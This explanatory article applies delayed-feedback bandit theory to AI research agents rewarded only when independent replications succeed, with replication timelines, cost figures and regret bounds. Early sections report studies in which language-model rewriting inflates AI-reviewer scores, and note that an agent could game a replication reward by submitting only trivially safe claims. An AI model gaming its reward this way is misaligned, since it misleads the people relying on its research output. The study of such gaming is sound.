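# Learning from Delayed Replication: Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Theory for Research Agents

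## What is a replication-gated reward, and what does learning from one involve?

A replication-gated reward is a reward that a research agent (an AI system that does research) receives for a claim only after an independent team repeats the work and finds the same result. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Much of the theory in that field assumes that the reward arrives immediately after the action. A replication can take months or years, and an agent that works at machine speed will keep acting in the meantime.

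Suppose an agent submits 20 claims a day and receives the verdict on each, the reported success or failure of its replication, 180 days later. By the time it learns the verdict on one claim, it has submitted about 3,600 more, out of the 36,500 it submits over five years. We can study how much this wait slows the agent down using the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with repeated choices among options of unknown value, and in particular the part of that theory that covers delayed feedback.

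### Why wait for a replication

Some scores are available sooner than a replication result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that turns an idea into a finished machine-learning paper, and an Automated Reviewer that can score the paper as soon as it is finished. On papers from the year after its training data ended, the reviewer matched conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66% (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers). Human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment reached the same figure, but the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, against 17% for the humans.

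Yamada and colleagues used the score to compare versions of their system. Using it as a training reward is riskier, because training favours whatever raises the score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 60 conference submissions, each with an AI-written review. The model rewrote each paper once, with no new experiments, for about 25 cents. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 10.

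Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, objected that this prompt left room for real revisions, and ran a stricter test on 984 papers: ten rounds of editing, with all substantive changes forbidden. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. But when the team rescored the unedited papers, 27% rose and 28% fell, so the effect of editing was smaller than the first figures suggest. A looser prompt modelled on the one from Baumann and colleagues produced no significant gain. Cosmetic editing therefore makes a noisy score only slightly more likely to rise. However, neither team trained an agent to maximize the score, and training involves a far more persistent search for ways to raise it than ten rounds of editing.

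Polished prose does little to help a claim when a second team has to run the experiment. But an agent can raise its success rate by making only claims that are very unlikely to fail. A reward for replication alone is the same for a dull result as for an important one, so its designer would have to weigh importance separately.

In computational fields, a replication can be quick. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce single figures from published papers within an hour, and a second AI system spent up to ten minutes grading each attempt. But the agent is rewarded for repeating other people's work, and the time limit often forces it to run a scaled-down version of the experiment. A full independent replication is still slow, so using one as a reward requires a theory of learning from delayed rewards.

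### Two strategies and the regret of choosing between them

Suppose the agent has two research strategies and doesn't know how often claims from either one replicate. Strategy A looks for anomalies in existing data, and its claims replicate 60% of the time. Strategy B extends recently published results, and its claims replicate 50% of the time. In each round the agent picks a strategy, submits one claim, and earns 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it fails. It never finds out how a claim from the other strategy would have done. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler's choice among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and each strategy is called an arm.

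Over 1,000 rounds an agent that always used A would expect 600 successes. One that split its claims evenly would expect 550. The difference of 50 is its regret, the reward lost compared with always using the best single strategy. The same number comes out if one counts mistakes. The gap between the strategies, written Δ, is 0.10, and the agent chose B 500 times, which makes 500 × 0.10 = 50. In the notation of Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, with μ* for the average reward of the best strategy and a₁, a₂, … for the strategies chosen,

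R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)] = Δ(a₁) + … + Δ(a_T).

Each round adds to the regret the gap between the best strategy's average success rate and that of the strategy chosen, so a round spent on the best strategy adds nothing. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) groups the same sum by strategy, multiplying each strategy's gap by the number of times the learner chose it. The formula uses average success rates rather than observed successes, so it leaves out the luck of individual outcomes.

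Suppose the invented agent now has ten strategies, one whose claims replicate 60% of the time and nine whose claims replicate 50% of the time. If it learned nothing and chose at random for all 36,500 claims, it would pick a worse strategy nine times in ten, lose an average of 0.09 in reward per claim, and end with a regret of 3,285.

### Exploring, exploiting and two ways to do both

Early results can mislead an agent. After ten verdicts on each of A and B, there is about a one in four chance that B, the worse strategy, has more successes. If the agent then commits to B, it loses 0.10 on every later claim and never discovers the mistake, because it gets no further verdicts on A. If it keeps testing both strategies forever, it loses 0.10 on every test of B. Trying strategies to learn about them is called exploring, and using the one that looks best is called exploiting. A learner has to trade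 one off against the other.

Two standard learners handle the trade-off with confidence intervals, which are ranges that very probably contain a strategy's true success rate. Slivkins sets the interval's half-width at √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of results seen from that strategy, so the interval narrows as results come in.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) method always picks the strategy whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Suppose A has 55 successes in 100 verdicts and B has 4 in 10. B has the lower average, but its interval is wide enough that its upper end is higher, so UCB tries B next. UCB can choose a strategy because it has done well or because the learner knows little about it, and both are decent reasons to try it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe this principle as optimism, meaning that the learner considers the worlds consistent with the data and acts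 as if the most favourable one were real.

Successive elimination is a simpler algorithm that uses all remaining strategies equally often and permanently drops one as soon as the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. With Slivkins's formula and T = 36,500, the intervals of a 60% and a 50% strategy stop overlapping after roughly 8,400 verdicts on each, whereas an ordinary significance test would need fewer than 400. For ten strategies, the formula requires 84,000 verdicts, more than twice the number of claims the agent makes in five years. It requires so many because it guarantees, with near certainty, that every interval contains its strategy's true success rate in every round. Later versions of UCB have tightened the constants, but the textbook constants are still a poor guide to how many verdicts an agent will need in practice.

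### Adding the wait

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that chooses a strategy in round t and sees that round's reward only at the end of round t + d. The delay d can differ from round to round, and it can be infinite, which covers a claim that nobody ever tries to replicate. For the invented agent, a 180-day delay at 20 claims a day gives d = 3,600.

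Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, use nearly the same set-up, except that each result carries a timestamp, so the learner knows which decision it belongs to. This version matches replication more closely, because a replication report names the claim it tested. Results can also arrive out of order. For example, a claim from March may get its verdict before a claim from January.

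In both models, a success is worth 1 whether the agent sees it tomorrow or in three years. Delay therefore does harm only by leaving the agent with less information when it chooses.

The extent of that harm depends on the learner. Before the first verdict comes back, all the intervals are equally wide, so UCB cannot rank the strategies. The version that Lancewicki and colleagues analyse breaks ties by a fixed order, so after trying each strategy once, it would give nearly all of its first 3,600 claims to the first strategy in that order. Successive elimination would give each strategy 360.

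The analysis also depends on whether the strategies keep their value. In the stochastic setting, each strategy's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so a strategy whose findings replicate 60% of the time in the first year still does so in the fifth. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare the adversarial setting to a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round. A guarantee must then hold for any sequence of payoffs, and the learner has to randomise, because an owner who could predict its next choice could make that choice worthless. Research strategies do lose value, for instance when a method has used up the easy findings in a field. The adversarial setting covers such decline, but its guarantees are pessimistic because they must also cover every other sequence of payoffs. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret in the stochastic setting and multiplies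 it in the adversarial one.

Regret also becomes harder to interpret when the learner's choices alter later payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the payoffs the learner received then don't show what it would have received by sticking to a single strategy. An agent that submits 7,300 claims a year to one field could easily alter its later payoffs.

### Late feedback and end-of-chain rewards

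The word "delay" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. So far it has meant that feedback reaches the learner after it has already made later decisions. The same problem arises when each attempt takes many steps. In *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020), the learner sees what happened in episode k, one complete run of a task, only at the end of episode k + d. The episode itself runs normally, but *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) explains that the delay limits the information available to later episodes. Most algorithms for such tasks assume that the learner sees everything at the end of each episode, an assumption that *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rejects as unrealistic for nearly all practical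 uses.

An end-of-chain reward is a single outcome that follows many actions, with little evidence of which ones earned it. A chess player learns the result as soon as the game ends, so the feedback isn't late, but the credit must still be divided among forty moves. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) review the methods for doing this in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This problem gets confused with late feedback partly because the vocabulary overlaps. *Credit Assignment* (2023), which discusses decision makers who learn the outcome only after their last move, uses "feedback delay" for the gap between a decision and its outcome.

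A research claim has both problems, a delayed reward and a long chain of decisions. The agent reads, picks a hypothesis, writes code, decides which data to exclude and drafts a paper, then waits half a year for the replication result. The two problems need different remedies, because faster replication would shorten the wait without showing which of two hundred steps made a claim fail. The bandit model ignores the individual steps and treats the whole claim as one decision.

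### How well the model fits research

| In the bandit model | In research | For the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (arm) | A way of choosing or doing research | 10 strategies |
| Round | One claim submitted | 36,500 in five years |
| Reward | The verdict on the claim | 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Gap (Δ) | Difference in replication rates | 0.10 |
| Delay (d) | Claims submitted while one verdict is outstanding | 3,600 |

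Bandit theorems are proven, but applying them to replication is an inference, because there appears to be no published regret analysis of replication-gated rewards. The inference is only as good as the match between the two in this table, which is loose in several places.

A strategy that works in protein chemistry may fail in economics, and a single success rate hides this. Slivkins describes contextual bandits, in which the learner first sees some facts about each case and tries to learn which strategy suits which kind of case. This is closer to research, but the learner must estimate more from the same number of verdicts. Claims from one strategy may also share a dataset or a bug and so replicate or fail together, whereas the stochastic model treats every result as an independent draw. A hundred such verdicts carry less information than the model's formulas imply.

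Verdicts can also be wrong. Falck and colleagues stress that a paper leaves out much of the work behind it, so whoever repeats the work has to guess at missing details, and a failed replication may reflect a bad guess. Suppose that 60% of the claims from the best strategy are sound, compared with 50% of those from the others, and that replications err one time in ten in either direction. The observed success rates are then 58% and 50%. This shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.08, and because the number of verdicts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, the agent needs over 50% more of them. Errors that favour one strategy are worse, because collecting more verdicts doesn't correct them.

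Strategies also do not form a fixed list. Slivkins mentions models in which arms become unavailable for a while ("sleeping" bandits) or permanently ("mortal" ones), and others with infinitely many arms, where a result from one arm gives some information about similar arms. These models help with strategies that come and go, but they help less when training changes the agent itself, because a replication result may then arrive for a strategy the agent no longer uses.

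## How long does a replication verdict take, and how many claims wait for one?

The invented agent's 180-day wait is an assumption, and real waits can be much shorter or much longer. A typical replication in a large cancer biology project took between three and four years, while an AI system can rerun the analysis behind a political science paper in ten minutes. The rerun reuses the original data, but the cancer project repeated experiments to collect new data. Only some kinds of replication have become fast, so how many claims are left waiting depends heavily on which kind the reward depends on.

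### Four years in the laboratory

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020 and set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the project took a mean of 197 weeks to go from selecting a paper to having the finished replication study accepted. The median was 181 weeks, and the middle half of the papers took between 102 and 257 weeks, or roughly two to five years.

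| Phase | Mean (weeks) | Median (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the replication | 30 | 31 |
| Peer review of the protocol | 19 | 18 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 | 3 |
| Running the experiments | 90 | 88 |
| Analysing the data and writing up | 24 | 23 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 | 18 |

These figures leave out the time before anyone selected the papers. The originals appeared between 2010 and 2012, one to three years before the project began. For the 23 papers with at least one completed experiment, the replication report was published five to eleven years after the original, with a median of seven. An agent's claims would also have to wait for a laboratory, unless someone had reserved capacity.

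AI could shorten much of the desk work. Design was slow partly because none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for the team to write a protocol without asking questions. For about a third of them, the original authors gave no help or never replied. A research agent can log everything it does and answer a replicator's questions immediately, so this part of the delay could nearly disappear. Delays in getting materials are harder to shorten. The team requested cells, antibodies or other key materials for 136 of the experiments. It waited more than a year for a legal agreement to transfer one plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and eventually remade the plasmid itself.

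The two rounds of peer review took 41 weeks in total. AI reviewers could write their reports in minutes, though the evidence on how well they judge papers is a reason for caution. A reward scheme could also skip the second round by fixing the criterion for success in the protocol and giving the reward as soon as the data meet it. One of the cancer replications shows why that might be wise. Reviewers of its protocol raised no concern about using different cell lines from the original study. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the cell lines explained the failure and asked the team to label the replication inconclusive.

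The experiments themselves took 90 weeks. Tumours in mice need time to grow, whatever software plans the work, and procedures often failed at the first attempt. Of the 76 experiments that the laboratories started, only 25 needed no change to the agreed protocol. In one of the others, the tumour cells were supposed to glow so that the team could track the disease, but the team could not detect any light in the mice. It had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study before it could test the drug.

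If design, both reviews, analysis and writing took no time, the mean would fall from 197 weeks to 102. Automating this desk work would still leave a wait of nearly two years, and shortening it further would require faster laboratories.

### Many replications never finish

Most of the planned cancer experiments produced no verdict. The team dropped 83 of the 193 after contacting the original authors, submitted protocols for 97, got 87 accepted, started 76 and completed 50. Errington and colleagues had budgeted $25,000 per paper, but the average replication study cost $52,574, excluding the cost of the staff who ran the project. To save money for experiments that were further along, the team abandoned some viable ones that were still at an early stage. A missing verdict in this project is therefore weak evidence against the original claim.

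Replications in the social sciences finish more often once they begin. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, describe the replications in SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that developed automated ways to estimate how far a research claim can be trusted. Out of 1,500 eligible papers, research teams started replications for 198 and completed them for 164 (83%). Most eligible papers never reached that stage, because each needed a team with the right expertise and enough resources. The original papers date from 2009 to 2018, and the collected results came out in April 2026, at least seven years after the newest of them. That interval is an upper limit on how long the replications took, because it also includes the years before the programme selected the papers and the time spent compiling the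 joint report.

About half of these replications succeeded, 49% if each paper counts once and 55% if each claim does. The invented agent's weaker strategies, with their 50% success rate, are thus about as reliable as published social science. The 49% uses the usual criterion for success, a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, but the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues tried. Whoever sets a replication-gated reward has to pick one of these criteria, and an agent will learn to satisfy it.

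The programme needed hundreds of researchers to produce verdicts on 274 claims. The invented agent submits that many in two weeks.

### Minutes, when the data stay the same

The easiest check on a published analysis is to run the original code on the original data. A harder check is to redo the analysis from the data and a description of the methods, without the code. Researchers usually call both "reproduction" and reserve "replication" for a test on new data.

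*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that reproduces published results by downloading a paper's files, running the code and comparing the output with the published tables. Claude, a language model, directs the process and chooses a repair when something breaks, while fixed programs do all the calculations. The median paper that reached this stage took less than ten minutes, and the most complex ones took about an hour. In a second task, the system worked within days through an enlarged version of a project that had originally taken about four years of manual work.

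The main test covered 384 political science papers. The system reproduced every coefficient in the main regression tables for 237 of the 251 papers with usable data and code, or 94%. Of the 147 failures across the full sample, 133 were due to missing files, since 109 papers had no public code and data and 24 relied on restricted data. A reward scheme could avoid most of these failures by refusing any claim submitted without its data and code.

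AI was much worse at reproducing published results in 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on events held that year, in which 103 teams of researchers had seven hours to reproduce selected results from social science papers. Teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time, and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant succeeded 91% of the time. Teams that had to leave the work to ChatGPT, and could not look at the paper, data or code themselves, succeeded 37% of the time and were slower. Because they used 2024 models, the 37% is now mainly of historical interest. The paper also cites the cost of human checking as about $365 per study at leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association, both less than a fiftieth of the cost of a cancer replication.

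Without the original code, the results are less dependable. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the analyses of 48 papers from descriptions of their methods. Humans had already reproduced the results of all 48. Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". The best agent also ran the longest and cost the most. Discrepancies arose most often because the paper had left out a detail, such as which value in the dataset stood for which political party.

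When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers, the overall grades for each table were mostly stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. A reward based on a single coefficient would therefore depend partly on chance.

The greater weakness of reproduction is that it cannot detect a fluke. It can expose coding mistakes and invented numbers, but a pattern that arose by chance in the original data will reappear whenever someone reruns the code. In political science, Xu and Yang could reproduce 94% of the papers with usable files, while only about half of the 15 political science papers in the SCORE programme replicated. The samples differ and the second is small, but the gap is wide. An agent rewarded for successful reruns would mostly learn to submit code that runs.

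### When new data are cheap

A replication can use existing data instead of a new experiment. For 66 of the 164 SCORE papers, the replicators found existing data that the original authors had not used. Replications of these papers succeeded 51% of the time, close to the 48% for papers where the replicators collected new data. An AI system could do this kind of replication without a laboratory if it could find the data.

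Finding the data has been the hard part. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 19 SCORE papers of this kind. The better agents ran the analyses well when they were given the new data, but when they had to search the web for it, none found every source it needed for more than three of the 19 papers. The best model, GPT-5, agreed with the human replicators' verdict on 15 papers, but always giving the more common verdict would have matched at least 14.

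The errors also went in one direction. Nguyen and colleagues' scores imply that GPT-5 recognised all five failed replications but wrongly judged four of the 14 successful ones to have failed. An agent that relied on such a replicator would lose more than a quarter of the rewards it had earned. The sample is tiny and newer models may do better, but anyone planning to automate replication should check for one-sided errors like these.

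Machine-learning experiments are computations, so even a replication with new experiments can be quick. Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained to reproduce figures within an hour, trains models and runs simulations from scratch on one seventh of a graphics processor. It is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and delegates the programming to a much larger coding agent. The team trained it on 242 figures from machine-learning papers and tested it on 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. On 60% of the test figures, it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even though its coding agent also used GPT-5.5.

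An AI judge gave these scores, and it is unclear how well it measures replication quality. On the tasks where it disagreed most with a simpler judge, its rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement). The experts also agreed only weakly with one another (0.30).

The judge's criteria are a bigger concern for a reward scheme than the judge's noise. Two of the five criteria are how closely the new figure matches the published one and how well the replication supports the paper's claim, so training pushes Faraday towards confirming the papers it works on. That does little harm if most of the papers are right, but a source of verdicts must report failures as reliably as successes. To do that, Faraday would need a different reward, for example one based on papers whose replication results humans already know.

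The fast methods cover computational experiments and, with some help, questions that existing data can answer. When a claim about people, animals or materials needs new measurements, no comparable method has removed the wait.

### From days to pending claims

Bandit theory measures delay in decisions, so the calendar has to be converted. If an agent submits r claims a day and each verdict takes L days, the number of pending claims, written σ, is

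σ = r × L.

For the invented agent, the number of claims awaiting a verdict starts at zero and climbs by 20 a day until it reaches 20 × 180 = 3,600. From day 180 onwards, 20 verdicts arrive for every 20 new claims, so the total stays level. If the lags vary, the formula still holds on average with L as the mean lag. Queueing theorists call this result Little's law.

With a lag of one day, the same agent would have 20 claims pending. An agent that produced claims ten times as fast, with the original lag of 180 days, would have 200 × 180 = 36,000 pending.

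| Source of the lag | Lag (days) | Pending at 20 claims a day | Pending at 200 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day rerun | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Running example | 180 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Cancer biology without the desk work | 714 | 14,280 | 142,800 |
| Cancer biology, mean | 1,379 | 27,580 | 275,800 |

Computational replication could reduce the number of claims waiting for a verdict to about one. Faraday's hour of work and the judge's ten minutes add up to 70 minutes, and an agent that makes 20 claims a day submits one every 72 minutes. With the mean lag from cancer biology, the same agent would submit three quarters of its five-year total before it received its first verdict.

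A faster agent waits just as long for its first verdict. The agent that makes 200 claims a day still has to wait until day 180, and by then it has made ten times as many uninformed choices as the slower agent. Both agents have about 10% of their five-year total of claims pending at any time.

The formula uses a fixed lag, which assumes that the replicators can keep up. If they can finish only five verdicts a day, the backlog grows by 15 claims a day and reaches 5,475 after a year. A claim submitted then would wait three years for its turn. So a faster agent can lengthen its own delay unless replication capacity grows with it.

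Money limits that capacity. At the price of the cancer studies, 20 replications a day would cost over a million dollars a day, or about $1.9 billion over the five years. Human reruns of the same claims would cost about $13 million at $365 each. A funder could instead replicate a random quarter of the claims. This would keep the lag at 180 days, but the agent would get only a quarter of the verdicts.

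Replications that are never finished also add to the number of pending claims. SCORE teams left 17% of the replications they started incomplete. If the same share of the agent's claims never received a verdict, about 6,300 would be permanently unresolved after five years. Together with those still in progress, about 9,250 would be pending, more than twice the figure from the formula. Closing claims after a deadline would stop this growth, but the scheme would still need a rule for whether a closed claim counts as a failure or as no information.

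## How much does the wait cost when good research strategies stay good?

If each strategy's replication rate stays constant for all five years, the wait reduces the agent's successful replications by roughly its number of pending claims multiplied by the average gap. This average includes the best strategy, whose gap is zero. For the invented agent, the average gap is 0.09, so the loss is 3,600 × 0.09 = 324 successful replications, compared with the roughly 21,900 that the best strategy would have produced over the same period. The loss occurs once, near the beginning, and hardly grows if the agent works for longer.

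### Why delay adds to regret

Joulani and colleagues proved the first general result of this kind by placing a buffer between an ordinary bandit learner and the delayed verdicts. The buffer holds one queue of verdicts per strategy. When the learner picks a strategy, it gets the next verdict from that strategy's queue and can pick again immediately. If the queue is empty, the agent submits claims from that strategy until a verdict on one of that strategy's claims arrives.

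This works because, in the stochastic setting, all verdicts on one strategy are interchangeable. A verdict on a January claim is as informative about the strategy as a verdict on a March claim, so the learner sees the same kind of data as it would without any delay. The only extra cost comes from claims submitted while a queue was empty, and for each strategy these cannot outnumber its pending claims. So

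regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum, over strategies, of Δ × (the most claims that strategy ever has pending).

If strategies changed in value, a January verdict would be a poor guide to March, and the delay would multiply the regret.

Irregular delays make little difference. Joulani and colleagues also showed that when delays are random with a finite mean, the peak number of pending claims stays close to that mean. By their formula, a mean delay of 3,600 rounds gives an expected peak of at most about 4,010 pending claims, even if some verdicts take a day and others take years.

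Joulani and colleagues' bound on regret is loose because it allows for 3,600 pending claims under every strategy. For nine inferior strategies, the delay term is 9 × 0.10 × 3,600 = 3,240, almost as much as the agent would lose by choosing at random for five years. They had no lower bound for bandits, so they could not tell how much of this regret was unavoidable.

### A tighter bound and its proof

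Most of it was not. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, proved that regret is at most of the order

(the sum of ln T / Δ over the inferior strategies) + σ × (the average gap),

where σ is the largest number of claims pending at any time. The first term is the usual cost of exploring without delay. The simpler version of their algorithm multiplies the second term by the logarithm of the number of strategies, which is 2.3 for ten strategies, and a more complicated version removes this factor. The bound holds for any sequence of delays fixed in advance, so replicators can work through the claims at an irregular pace.

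The proof builds on successive elimination. A strategy with gap Δ stays in use until the learner has seen about ln T / Δ² verdicts on its claims. Each of those claims loses Δ on average, for a total of about ln T / Δ. When the learner drops the strategy, some of its claims are still pending. These are the waste due to delay, because with immediate verdicts the learner would have dropped the strategy before submitting them.

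Successive elimination divides its claims evenly among the remaining strategies, so when k remain, each accounts for about σ/k of the pending claims. As strategies drop out one by one, these shares add up to σ × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2). The sum in brackets produces the logarithm.

Schlisselberg and colleagues replaced the largest gap in the formula with the average gap by making the learner slower to drop strategies. The learner waits until the confidence intervals are several widths apart, so it drops the worst strategies roughly first, while many others still share the pending claims. Suppose one of the nine inferior strategies never produced a claim that replicated. The largest gap would be 0.60, and an earlier bound by Lancewicki and colleagues, which uses the largest gap, would put the loss from delay at about 2,160. The average gap would rise only to 0.14, so the formula that uses it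 would give a loss of 504.

No learner can do much better than this. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that the learner has no verdicts during the first d rounds, so it has no evidence for one ranking of the strategies over another. For at least one ranking, its first d choices must lose the average gap each time. Their theorem includes a factor of one half, so it guarantees a loss of about 162 for the invented agent, compared with 324 in the upper bound. An agent could avoid this loss only if it knew something about its strategies before the first verdict.

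### The cost for ten strategies

For T = 36,500, ln T is about 10.5. If we ignore constant factors, each inferior strategy adds 10.5 / 0.10 = 105 to the regret, and all nine add about 945. The delay adds another 324, for a total of about 1,270. Choosing strategies at random would give a regret of 3,285.

The same figures follow from the agent's timeline. The agent needs about 10.5 / 0.10² = 1,050 verdicts on each of the ten strategies, or 10,500 in all. It takes 525 days to submit that many claims, then waits 180 days for the last verdict. Until day 705 it uses all ten strategies equally and loses an average of 0.09 on each of about 14,100 claims. After that it uses only the best strategy.

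The figure of 945 leaves out constants, which matter a great deal here. The bound that Joulani and colleagues proved for UCB multiplies the exploration term by 8, which gives about 7,560. The agent could lose at most 3,650 even if it picked an inferior strategy every time, so the bound is useless for a five-year project. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) quotes a classic lower bound by Lai and Robbins that comes to about 460 for these ten strategies, though it strictly applies only in the limit of very long runs. Since 945 is about twice that, it is a rough but reasonable guess at what a good learner would lose.

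The balance is very different for other kinds of replication. If reruns came back the next day, 20 claims would be pending and the loss from the delay would be about 2. With the mean lag of the cancer biology project, 27,580 claims would be pending. The agent would have to submit about 38,000 claims before it could drop any strategy, which is more than it submits in five years. It would therefore do no better than choosing at random.

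Regret covers every claim submitted during the five years, including the last 3,600, whose verdicts arrive after the five years end. Pike-Burke and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that the learner should eventually receive those rewards. If the project's funding stopped on the last day, even an agent that had used the best strategy from the start would miss about 2,160 rewards, so that loss does not count as regret.

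### Choosing before the verdicts arrive

A learner loses little to delay only if it spreads its claims across strategies while it waits. To collect m verdicts on each of K strategies, successive elimination needs about Km + d rounds, because claims from all the strategies are pending at the same time. According to Lancewicki and colleagues, UCB can need K(m + d), since it may wait the full delay separately for each strategy. For the invented agent, successive elimination needs about 14,100 claims, while UCB can need 46,500.

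UCB's total loss can grow in proportion to K × d, where K is the number of strategies and d is the number of rounds before a verdict arrives. The proof uses an example in which the best strategy always succeeds and the others succeed half the time. After UCB has tried each strategy once, every strategy whose first claim succeeded has the same score as the best one. UCB uses whichever comes first in its fixed order until a second verdict on it arrives, about d rounds later. Even if that verdict is another success, the confidence interval narrows and the score falls, so UCB moves on to the next tied strategy and spends about d more rounds on it.

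That is a worst case, but the weakness also appears in ordinary simulations. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated 20 strategies with success rates between 25% and 75%. UCB did better with no delay, but successive elimination overtook it when the delay reached around 200 rounds. The invented agent's delay is 3,600 rounds. In 2021 they did not know whether any optimistic method could match one that tries the strategies in turn.

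For each strategy, Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates, starting with all rates equally likely. Before each claim, it draws a random value from each distribution and picks the strategy with the highest draw. The ten distributions are identical until the first verdict, so each strategy gets about 360 of the first 3,600 claims. As verdicts come in, the weaker strategies have the highest draw less often, so the agent can start favouring the better ones long before the strategies' confidence intervals separate.

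Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, showed that delay also adds to the regret of Thompson sampling. In their proof, the delay term grows in proportion to the number of strategies, whereas for successive elimination it grows with the logarithm of that number. They could not say whether this difference is real or comes from the proof. In their simulations with 20 strategies and a delay of 250 rounds, Thompson sampling had much lower regret than the other two methods, and its regret levelled off far earlier.

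Another of their simulations looks more like a replication backlog. The results for each of five strategies wait in their own queue and come out one at a time, so using a strategy heavily lengthens its delay. Thompson sampling again did best, although no theory covers this kind of delay. It did badly in some tests where the length of the delay depended on the result, but it seems the best default of the three when the delay doesn't depend on the result.

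### Slow, missing and unlabelled verdicts

A few very slow replications can raise the mean delay enormously and still do little harm. Lancewicki and colleagues write d(q) for the number of rounds within which a fraction q of the verdicts arrive, so that d(½) is the median delay. They show that for any q, the regret of successive elimination is at most of the order

(1/q) × (the sum of ln T / Δ) + d(q).

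If a learner ignored every verdict that took longer than d(q), it would still receive a fraction q of them, so it would need 1/q times as many claims to learn the same amount. The actual algorithm uses late verdicts too, and it doesn't need to know q or d(q). The bound holds for whichever q makes it smallest. With q = ½, regret is at most about twice the usual regret from exploration, plus the median delay.

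Suppose nine verdicts in ten take 180 days and the tenth takes ten years. The mean delay is then 527 days, almost three times as long as before. But at q = 0.9, the loss from exploration rises only from 945 to 1,050, and the loss from delay is still about 324.

The same formula covers verdicts that never arrive, even though they make the mean delay infinite. If 17% of replications are never finished, as in the SCORE programme, the exploration term rises to about 1,140. Roughly 9,250 claims would be pending after five years, and multiplying that number by the average gap gives a delay term of over 800. This is too pessimistic, because claims that will never get a verdict only reduce the flow of information and don't hold up the learner for longer and longer.

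Replicating too few claims, however, can leave the agent without enough verdicts. If a funder replicated only a random quarter of the claims, the agent would have to make about 42,000 claims to get the 10,500 verdicts it needs, but it makes only 36,500. All of this assumes that good and bad results are equally likely to arrive late or go missing, which may not be true of real replications.

The best strategy may also be the hardest to check, for example if its claims need laboratory work while claims from the others need only a rerun. Successive elimination would keep using the inferior strategies, at a loss, until enough verdicts on the best one came in. Lancewicki and colleagues propose a version that works in phases and, within each phase, uses only the strategies that still need more verdicts. If the best strategy is the slow one, the agent uses it during the wait and so loses nothing.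 In their simulation of ten strategies, where the learner saw only a tenth of the results from the best one, the phased version lost less than the ordinary one. But its guarantee has an extra factor of ln T in the delay term.

Pike-Burke and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the learner sees only the total reward that arrives in each round, as if replicators announced that 12 claims had succeeded this week without naming them. They showed that delay still only adds to regret if the learner knows the average delay. Their method uses one strategy for a long stretch, so that most of the results arriving during the stretch belong to it. This would not work for the invented agent, because each stretch would have to last much longer than 180 days, and even ten stretches of 180 days would take up 1,800 of the 1,825 days. Labelling verdicts takes almost no effort, so there is little reason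 to leave them unlabelled.

### What a faster agent gains

For an agent that makes 200 claims a day, the delay term rises tenfold to 3,240, but the exploration term rises only to about 1,150 because ln T grows slowly.

| Claims a day | Days to submit enough claims | Day it drops the inferior strategies | Lost to exploration | Lost to delay | Lost per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 525 | 705 | 945 | 324 | 3.5 |
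| 200 | 64 | 244 | 1,150 | 3,240 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 188 | 1,360 | 32,400 | 0.9 |

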